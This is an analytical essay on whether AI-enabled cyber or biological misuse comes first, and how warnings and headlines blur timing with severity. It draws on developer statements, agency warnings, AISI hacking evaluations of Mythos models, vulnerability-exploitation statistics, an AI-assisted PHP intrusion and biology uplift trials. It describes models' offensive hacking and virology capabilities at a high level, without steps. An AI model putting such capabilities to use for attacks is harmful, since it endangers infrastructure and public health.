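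Ord also argues for starting early on work that has what the essay calls serial depth, where each stage must be complete before the next can begin. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If the three-year defence in the example is like that, extra money next year won't get it finished on time. If a larger team could finish it in 18 months, there are six months to spare. Ord was least certain of this factor and noted that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most.

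Nobody knows when the distant danger will arrive, and averaging the possible dates can mislead. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in two years or in five, and a defence takes three years to prepare. The average is three and a half years, which seems to leave six months before work must begin. But even if work starts today, there is a 50% chance of a year without protection, and waiting a year would make that gap two years.

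Waiting to see which date is right doesn't help, because we may find out only when the danger arrives. Ord makes this argument about the arrival of transformative AI in *Broad Timelines*. Ord compares officials who pick a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The paper recommends hedging against early arrival while keeping some effort on projects that take years to produce results.

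### Whether the two channels compete

The one-team example assumes that work on one danger holds up work on the other. That is true of some resources, such as a minister's time or a fixed budget, but others can hardly be moved between the two. A virologist isn't much use for fixing software, and gains nothing by waiting until others have fixed it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that direct work on the risk of AI taking control from people has most effect if advanced AI comes towards the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, while funding has most effect if it comes towards the late end. An organisation might likewise do well to put this year's staff time into one danger and its long-term money into the other.

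Attention to a danger doesn't reliably bring funding either. The Stimson Center worries that the effort to keep models like Mythos away from attackers may divert funds from making computer systems more resilient. It notes that in the year of the alarm over Mythos, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cyber defence agency. The competition here is between two ways of dealing with cyber risk, so it isn't evidence that work on cyber threats takes resources from work on biological ones. But it does suggest that calling a danger urgent may not secure funding even for defences against that danger.

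Some measures address both cyber and biological risks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, it added safeguards that passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In 2023, Amodei asked for a policy framework to cover as many risks as possible, with tests during a model's development and before its release. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which governments contribute classified intelligence and companies contribute data on suspicious users. Each of these can be built once for both risks, although the tests must differ. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* similarly claimed that work aimed at early scenarios tends to carry over well to later ones, and less well in reverse.

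Measures that protect against both cyber and biological threats strengthen the case for starting with the nearer danger, because much of the early work also helps against the later one. They do not replace defences that are slow to build and protect against only one threat. Work on those has to start early enough for them to be ready in time.

### Order of work and size of harm

The nearness of a danger can therefore justify dealing with it first. A government might start with cyber because attacks are under way, some defences are quick to build, and the teams and tests will be useful for biology too. These reasons could hold even if the worst biological attack were a thousand times as harmful as the worst cyberattack, so starting with cyber does not mean that officials consider it the greater danger.

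The order in which to deal with the two dangers can change even if the dangers themselves don't. Suppose engineers learn to build the defence against the distant danger in one year instead of three. The latest start date for that work moves from a year ago to a year from now, so the single team can deal with the near danger first and still finish the defence in time.

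## What developers, agencies and the press have said since 2023

If a government deals with cyber threats first, it has to explain why, and its listeners can easily take "first" to mean "worst". Whether they do depends partly on the speaker's exact words. To interpret a warning about AI misuse, it helps to ask when the speaker expects the harm, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and over what period these answers hold.

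A warning is *clear* if its wording distinguishes how soon a harm might come from how bad it would be, even if it leaves some of the four questions open. It is *ambiguous* if the wording could refer to either, and *sliding* if a claim about one turns into a claim about the other.

### "Two to three years"

In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate subcommittee that the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biology was a medium-term risk, two to three years away. He distinguished it from short-term risks, such as privacy, copyright and bias, and from long-term ones. Within two to three years, he said, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology".

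Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply knowledge that someone planning a biological attack can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time supplied some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to "a substantial risk" that models would supply all of it within two to three years if nobody added safeguards. This was a forecast of what models would be able to do, and he gave no date, likelihood or condition for an attack. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his slightly stronger spoken version, in which the models would be "enabling many more actors to carry out" large-scale biological attacks.

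Amodei also told senators that he wanted mandatory tests of new models, with priority for the misuse of "biology, cybersystems, or radiological materials" because of the "mix of imminence and severity". He applied both criteria to all three kinds of misuse together and did not rank cyber against biology on either one here.

Amodei said at the hearing that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Short-term risks were sooner and long-term risks might be worse, but medium-term risks were both imminent and severe. This clearly ranks the periods, but leaves it ambiguous how he ranked cyber and biological threats.

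Two years later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described to a Federal Reserve conference how foreign adversaries might use AI. According to News From The States, he said an adversary could "design a bio weapon to take down the power grid", or break into banks and steal Americans' money. The first example is ambiguous because a biological weapon wouldn't take down a power grid, so the article has probably merged two scenarios. As reported, Altman gave no date or likelihood for either example.

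### "I would bet against that"

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, separates the two claims most clearly. Biology worries him most because of its "very large potential for destruction" and "the difficulty of defending against ...". Some biological agents could kill millions of people. They also spread by themselves, while defenders have to detect the outbreak and then quickly vaccinate and treat huge numbers of people.

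He says AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them on a large scale and for state espionage, and he expects AI to become the main means of carrying out cyberattacks. He writes less about them than about biological attacks, which he considers worse, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

Amodei doesn't expect a biological attack the moment one becomes widely possible, and says he "would bet against that." He bases this on what he considers the best objection to his own view, that people may not want to do what a model could help them do. An attack might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular people. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack once the chances are "added up across millions of people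 and a few years of time".

As a hypothetical example of how these chances add up, suppose ten million people can use a model that would guide them through an attack, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying one out in a given year. The annual probability of an attack is then about 1%, or 0.1% if each person's chance is one in ten billion. Nobody could measure the difference between those two individual chances, yet a change of that size was enough to reverse the ranking in the example of channels A and B.

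Amodei gives no figure of his own for "serious risk". His ranking covers only destruction by individuals and small groups. He writes that we should worry, "likely substantially more so", about governments and other powerful bodies using AI to seize power, so the essay does not support the claim that biology is the worst AI risk of all.

Some of the coverage made the risk Amodei considered worst sound imminent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put his sentence about biology under the label "Rising terror threat", which suggests that an attack is becoming more likely, although the sentence is about destruction and defence. In Fortune, a photo caption in Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) described the essay as a warning about "AI's imminent risks". That description is fair for some of the risks in the essay but misleading for the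 biological attack, which Amodei ranked first among these dangers while betting that it would not happen immediately.

### "Totally possible"

In April 2026, Axios (2026) interviewed Altman about OpenAI's proposals for taxing and regulating advanced AI. By Axios' account, he named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats, without saying which was more immediate. On terrorists using AI to create new pathogens, he said it was "no longer a theoretical thing, or it's not going to be for much longer", which leaves unclear whether he thinks the danger has already arrived or is still approaching.

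Axios also wrote that officials and executives feared "a world-shaking cyberattack this year". According to QOSHE's *World-shaking cyberattack could hit in 2026, Sam Altman issues dire warning*, the interviewer asked Altman whether a catastrophic cyber event was realistic in the next 12 months. He answered, "I think that's totally possible."

Altman's answer is compatible with a probability of 0.1% or 30%, since an event with either probability is possible. If the attack would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm for the year is $10 billion at 0.1% and $3 trillion at 30%. The size of the attack also came from the question, and nobody asked him how many deaths or dollars would make an event catastrophic. In his own words, he made a milder prediction, that the next year would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate from cyber", though defenders who mitigate a threat may prevent the catastrophe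 altogether.

Altman's answer is ambiguous. QOSHE's article opens with him warning of an "upcoming" world-shaking attack, though he had agreed only that one was possible.

### "May soon follow"

By June, Amodei was leading with cyber risks. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the Mythos model had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", including disruption of finance and critical infrastructure. He thought biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

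Amodei's January essay ranks threats by how destructive they are and how hard they are to defend against, while his June essay ranks them in order of arrival. The two essays are therefore consistent, but a reader who assumed that each listed the most dangerous threat first would conclude that Amodei had changed his mind.

"Soon" is not a date, and the two to three years that Amodei forecast to the Senate in 2023 had almost passed by then. His forecast may still have been about right, since it concerned models without safeguards, and in January 2026 he thought that models were approaching the necessary knowledge or might already have it. But "biology in two to three years" can't be checked on its own, because it could refer to a capability, an attempt or an epidemic.

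The June essay at one point describes the risks in general as present, although by Amodei's own account only the cyber risk had arrived. He recalls that Anthropic had asked only for transparency while the dangers were uncertain, then writes that "now the risks are clearly here." On that basis he proposes compulsory testing by outside experts in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Testing for the risks that hadn't yet arrived may well be sensible, since tests and laws take time to prepare, but that reason doesn't require the risks to be present.

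### What the Five Eyes agencies wrote

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies published a joint warning, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform "both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". Most newspapers quoted the next sentence, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

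In context, the timeline of months refers to the change in capabilities. The agencies also say that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. They give no date for a major attack, but they write that adversaries are already using AI, so the first AI-assisted attack has happened.

They were writing for company boards, and they describe harm in business terms. They warn that "breaches will occur" and say preparation can stop these from growing into "major operational and financial crises". They don't mention deaths, sums of money or probabilities. Most of their advice is to install security updates faster, replace systems that no longer receive them, limit who has access, and rehearse for an incident. They admit that "these actions are not new". The text is clear, but its short sentence about the timeline is easy to misread when quoted alone.

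Headlines from the next day or so range from careful to wild:

- Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) adds nothing about size.
- The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) has AI outpacing cybersecurity "norms" in months, which is close to the agencies' point about outdated assumptions.
- CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* begins with the same sentence as The Straits Times, from the news agency AFP. In the headline, though, norms have become systems, and AI now bypasses them.
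- Regan, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, a CNN story, writes of major attacks that could overwhelm those defences.
- Basford Canales, in *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, a Guardian story, adds the word "devastating".
- Euronews' *Five Eyes warn of cyber threat ‘within months’ after US locks down* (2026) has the models "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses".
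- The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* has a careful headline, but its first sentence cites the Guardian for models "capable of taking down governments and businesses". The web address of a syndicated copy of the Guardian story contains similar words, so the Guardian's headline was probably stronger at first.
- Landes, in *Why Intel Agencies Say AI Could Destroy Governments By Next Year*, attributes to the agencies something that they never wrote.

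Most of the difference between the first headline and the last comes from two changes. Writers described an attack instead of a change in what models can do, and then added a claim about the attack's size. In the later items on the list, a claim about timing has become a claim about severity.

Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) makes a different error. It presents as a future threat something the agencies described as already happening. A company that believed it might conclude that no such attack could occur for a few months.

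These headlines show that the slide happens and that some editors avoided it, but because they are hand-picked, they can't show how common it is. Determining whether Reuters' wording or the Guardian's was typical would require a count of all the coverage or of a random sample.

### Two open letters

On 4 June 2026, scientists, security experts and the heads of several AI companies published a letter about biological weapons. They asked the US Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. The text is in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organise the letter. The NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, counted 69 signatories that week, including Altman, Amodei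 and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

The signatories note that AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates at answering questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but they call the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed". They see "a real possibility" that lack of knowledge will do less in future to keep biological weapons out of most people's hands. They don't say when this might happen or estimate how many people could die.

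The letter's signatories describe the need for a screening law as "urgent". They want Congress to act in its current session because the technology is changing fast, but they say the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. A measure can be urgent even if the danger is some years off, as long as delay is harmful. The letter counts as clear because it keeps the urgency of the law separate from any claim that an attack is near, a distinction found in few warnings.

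Later accounts didn't always keep that distinction. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026), the executives warn that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", which presents the possibility as a current fact. The US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted the "real possibility" accurately in a letter to the White House science office on 24 June, but wrote in the next sentence that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid" that someone could misuse. Even if a model can design a sequence, a company or a machine still has to make the DNA, and the signatories wanted checks at that step. Both texts make a danger that people fear mainly for its severity sound more immediate.

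The second letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, was published on 27 August and signed by more than 100 organisations. It begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories predict that in the coming months AI-enabled cyberattacks "will become far more widespread and sophisticated". They are more definite than Amodei, who had written "may" about biology, and Altman, who had said "possible".

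The letter's signatories confidently predict more attacks and more skilful ones, which need not mean larger losses. They list hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as being at risk, but don't estimate how much harm an attack on them would do. They also don't say when the window to prepare will close. That window is much the same idea as Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer", and the signatories could have used published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones to judge its length.

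Some press coverage added details that the letter didn't contain. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) said organisations "only have months to prepare", though the signatories hadn't specified how long the window would last. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) is stronger than the letter, and the article describes hospitals and water plants as "most at risk", a ranking the signatories never made. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* kept the letter's phrase in its headline but opened by saying that AI "may soon" carry out sophisticated attacks, suggesting that none had happened yet.

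### Government measures as statements

People also interpret government actions as warnings. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to let the federal government evaluate their products before a wider release, according to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. Euronews reported that the administration also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, and that the company shut down both models in response. A later Lawfare analysis dates this to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

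Testing before release is meant to catch a capability when it first appears, while a ban on foreign users is meant to delay attackers from getting it. Neither measure shows how likely officials think an attack is, or whether they consider cyber threats worse than biological ones. An official may restrict access to a model because export rules make that possible within days, even if a different danger would do more damage.

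The Five Eyes warning came ten days after the ban and looked to many like a comment on it. Euronews linked the two in its headline. Basford Canales pointed out that the agencies had not named any model or company.

None of the main statements since 2023 puts a number on likelihood:

| Statement | When | How likely | How bad | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Biology capability in two to three years | "Substantial risk", without safeguards | Large-scale attack | Ambiguous on cyber against biology |
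| Amodei, January 2026 | Cyber now, biology over a few years | "Serious risk" for biology | Millions of deaths or more for biology | Clear |
| Altman in Axios, April 2026 | Within a year, for cyber | "Totally possible" | Only in the question | Ambiguous |
| FAI letter, June 2026 | No date | "Real possibility" that barriers erode | "Outsized harm" | Clear |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Cyber now, biology soon | "May" for biology | No comparison | Clear on order, with one slide |
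| NSA text, June 2026 | Capabilities change within months | No estimate | Operational and financial crises | Clear |
| OpenAI letter, August 2026 | Coming months | "Will" | No estimate | Clear on timing only |

Phrases such as "serious risk" and "totally possible" don't give probabilities, so anyone ranking cyber and biological threats by expected harm would have to get the probabilities from elsewhere.

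### The pull of a deadline

Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose an urgent task over a more valuable one, even when the deadline gives them no reason to. Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee named this the "mere urgency effect" in a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In five experiments, they had people choose between a lower-paying task and a higher-paying one. More people picked the lower-paying task when it seemed about to expire.

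The design was meant to rule out sensible reasons for doing the urgent task first, such as the important task being harder, the urgent one paying sooner and more surely, or a plan to do the important one afterwards. With those reasons controlled for, anyone who chose the worse-paid task was choosing an inferior option.

The experiments apply only weakly to policy, though the effect might tempt a minister to spend a year on the latest computer break-ins while work on vaccines waits. Governments often start with the nearer danger for sensible reasons that the researchers excluded: the defence is quick, its benefit is surer, and the slower work can follow or go on alongside. Participants also knew what each task paid, whereas nobody knows the expected harm from either kind of attack. They were individuals making small choices, without the budgets, advisers and rivals that shape a government's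 decision.

The effect could explain why a person who knows that biology is worse still works on cyber first. It doesn't explain why anyone would come to think that cyber is worse because it is near, since someone who takes the lower-paying task needn't believe that it pays more. Showing that nearness makes a threat seem worse would take a different experiment, in which people read warnings that differ only in the date and then estimate the size of the harm.

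### Speakers who need attention now

Incentives are a more direct explanation. A speaker who wants a law passed or a budget approved this year does better to cite a danger that is already visible. Amodei writes in his June essay that while the dangers still lay ahead, it was "hard to convince most policymakers and companies" to do more than leave AI alone, and that he found them more open once Mythos had made the risk undeniable. Anyone seeking quick action therefore has good reason to present later dangers as part of the one that has arrived.

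Companies may also have money at stake. In its April column, Axios wrote that Altman "has every reason to hype the technology" to raise funds at higher valuations, and that OpenAI's policy paper was partly an attempt to shape regulation. Axios disclosed that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called OpenAI's paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

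In September, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", with its Astra model due within days. These statements could both alarm regulators and interest customers. Days later he told the same interviewer that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that neither claim was false and that OpenAI "needs both of them believed".

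Other signatories have commercial interests too. Security vendors and insurers signed the August letter, and vendors sell more when customers are worried. Some synthetic DNA makers that signed the June letter already screen their orders, so a legal requirement to screen would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem at Anthropic, where filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, so a company could save money by dropping them.

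But hype alone explains the record poorly. Someone who only wanted attention would call the danger both near and enormous. Amodei instead wrote that he would bet against immediate biological attacks, and the June signatories called the present evidence mixed, which made their warnings less alarming. The letter's hedge may have been added to get sceptics to sign, but that incentive would have made the text more accurate. Frightening officials can also hurt a company. Two months after Anthropic advertised what Mythos could do to other people's software, the US government restricted the company's best models, citing national security advice.

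A source's interest in a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. A vendor that sells protection against attacks may be right that they are increasing.

The headlines have a simpler explanation. An editor has about a dozen words, and "models that may change what attackers and defenders can do" is longer and duller than "attacks". Once an editor cuts the qualifying words, the next writer starts from the shortened version, as The Decoder did with the Guardian's. But lack of space doesn't force editors to turn a risk into attacks. Reuters had the same text and the same amount of room, and it used the three-word phrase "urgent cyber risk".

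## What capability tests and incidents show about timing

Capability tests and incident records each cover only part of the distance between a new capability and a catastrophe.

### What Mythos Preview did in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives AISI's results for a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

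Each exercise tests one skill, but a real break-in requires many skills in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

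By May, a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI's staff also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the tests may understate what the model can do, because its results were still improving at AISI's cap on how much text it could process in each attempt.

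Anthropic also ran the model on real software and reported thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working attack tools and combine those tools into complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to everyone.

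Anthropic was thus trying to delay access until well after the capability existed. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, attackers could have had an equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. That range is based on an average lag, and a particular skill may take more or less time to spread.

### Twice as many flaws, and the 1.4% that attackers use

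*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 as of 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, experts projected 96,000 for all of 2026.

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth to changes in how organisations report flaws. The surge is evidence that AI can find flaws, but it helps defenders as well as attackers, because published flaws are disclosed to everyone, often with a fix.

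The number of flaws that attackers use is better evidence about attacks. VulnCheck puts their share of published flaws at a steady 1.4% or so, which came to 1,363 by mid-November. Because the number of published flaws is growing fast, a steady share means that the number exploited is growing fast too. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 exploited flaws for the first half of the year, also 1.4% of those published. If the firm counted both figures in the same way, newly exploited flaws rose from about 80 a month before July to nearly 200 a month afterwards.

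Over a longer period, the share of published flaws that are exploited has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without affecting the number exploited, so the tracking site Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws. The fall therefore doesn't mean that attackers lost interest.

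The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in the two previous years. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, so these flaws seem no more dangerous than others. But the comparison includes only flaws whose finders disclosed their use of AI, and attackers who find flaws with AI have good reason not to disclose them.

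Google's threat researchers, who use a narrower count, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google*, an article in The Record (Greig, 2026). That is about two-thirds more per month. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study newly released fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

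These counts help date attacks, but they seldom show whether the attacker used AI. They also give equal weight to a flaw that one gang used against one shop and a flaw that shut down a hospital network.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that nobody could exploit, so its maintainers did not fix them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and organisations around the world rushed to install them (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

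By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and describes "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out. Both accounts can be right, because attackers can try thousands of servers and get into very few.

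A more serious case became public two days later. On 25 October, an attacker with suspected links to China had used the flaws to take control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports the findings of Dream, the Israeli security firm that uncovered the intrusion. The number of victims seems to have been small partly by the attacker's choice, since the attacker narrowed about 19,000 exposed devices to 240 by country and software version.

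Dream's evidence of AI use is circumstantial. The attacker's machines had Anthropic's coding tool and an AI hacking platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. This supports calling the operation AI-assisted, but it doesn't establish that AI ran the operation or that the attacker would have failed without it. Amodei's January essay makes the stronger claim that AI has already led some attacks.

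Whittaker judged at the end of October that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. A quiet month could mean either that the flaws were hard to exploit on a large scale or that the rush to fix them worked. Evidence from servers that never got the fix would help show which, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If attackers largely left unpatched servers alone too, the danger was probably smaller than people feared.

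### Virology questions and laboratory work

In biology, the best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. Its questions cover how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong, and they are hard even for expert virologists with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. SecureBio's researchers were shocked because they had designed the test to probe knowledge that people normally get from years of laboratory work.

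The test's questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes results from the test, treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. A high score shows that a model can give good advice to someone who asks the right question, but an untrained person may not know what to ask.

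*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice helps beginners do the work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instructors on five tasks modelled on making a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

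Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

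The results also suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

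A real project would be harder than the trial, in which participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It would also require all the steps to work together, whereas the trial tested them separately.

On the other hand, the results may understate what current models would add, because participants used older ones. GPT-5 was available to them only for the last two weeks, and by December 2026 most of the models they used were well over a year old. In AISI's cyber exercises, the success rate at expert level rose from zero to 73% in about a year. Progress at the laboratory bench may well be slower, but we can't infer from mid-2025 results what late-2026 models would add.

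The trial also did not include trained biologists. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. In exercises with Google's and Anthropic's models, experts generally worked faster with AI, while flattering or vague answers often misled novices.

### What Anthropic decided about its thresholds

Developers have to make decisions based on such results before they release a model. In September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower biological threshold, which covers known weapons. In November, it judged that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

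These judgements about capability depend on assumptions about attackers as well as on test scores. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in February, it wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", as Transformer reports. Anthropic also said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, partly because governments restrict that information. A cautious company may therefore treat a model as having reached a threshold because it can't show otherwise. Adding safeguards is then a sensible precaution, but it is weak evidence that an attack is near.

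If Anthropic's November judgement is right, that model did not yet provide substantial help with novel biological weapons. The higher threshold covers weapons whose harm could match or exceed that of COVID-19, but the company was judging whether the model provides the help, not how many people such a weapon would kill.

### Why cyber risk looks more certain

Security researchers can learn from a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

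Biological attacks are so rare that even a large change in the danger could go unnoticed. If they happened on average once every five years and AI doubled that rate, the chance of two years without an attack would fall only from 67% to 45%, so a two-year gap would be unsurprising either way. By contrast, if the number of exploited software flaws doubled, VulnCheck would see it within months.

Testing adds to the imbalance in evidence. AISI can build a copy of a company network and let a model carry out a full attack on it without hurting anyone. Nobody can ethically do the same with a biological attack, so researchers rely on quizzes and harmless substitutes. Even if a model were equally useful for both kinds of attack, the evidence of cyber risk would look stronger.

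The record of biological attacks is a small sample, but it still provides some evidence. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, yet biological attacks have stayed extremely rare. That suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the only thing preventing them, and perhaps not the main one. If so, a model that supplies knowledge may change the risk less than its test scores imply. This inference is limited, however, because people who have spent years earning a doctorate aren't a random sample of those who might misuse a chatbot.

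The range of reasonable estimates is therefore much wider for biology than for cyber. That range includes high probabilities as well as low ones, so the uncertainty is not evidence that the risk is small.

### What supports "cyber comes first"

| Evidence | Which date it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | Capability | Success against active defenders |
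| Counts of exploited flaws | Attacks | Whether the attackers used AI |
| The PHP intrusion of 25 October | Access and attacks | How much AI contributed |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Capability, for knowledge only | Whether the advice works in a novice's hands |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | Capability of mid-2025 models | Newer models and trained users |
| Anthropic's threshold judgements | Capability, as the company sees it | Whether a real attacker would benefit |

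The case that cyber misuse comes first is strongest when "first" means the date of the first attack. Attackers already use AI to break into computers, and there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

Whether AI capability came first in biology or cyber depends on the test. In spring 2025, a model beat most expert virologists at answering questions about laboratory work, a year before any model captured AISI's simulated 32-step network. But answering such questions is much further from an attack than capturing a simulated network, so the earlier date doesn't put biology ahead. On access, the PHP intrusion suggests that attackers already have useful AI tools for cyber. The biology trial had its safety filters off, so it provides little evidence about what an attacker could get from a public product.

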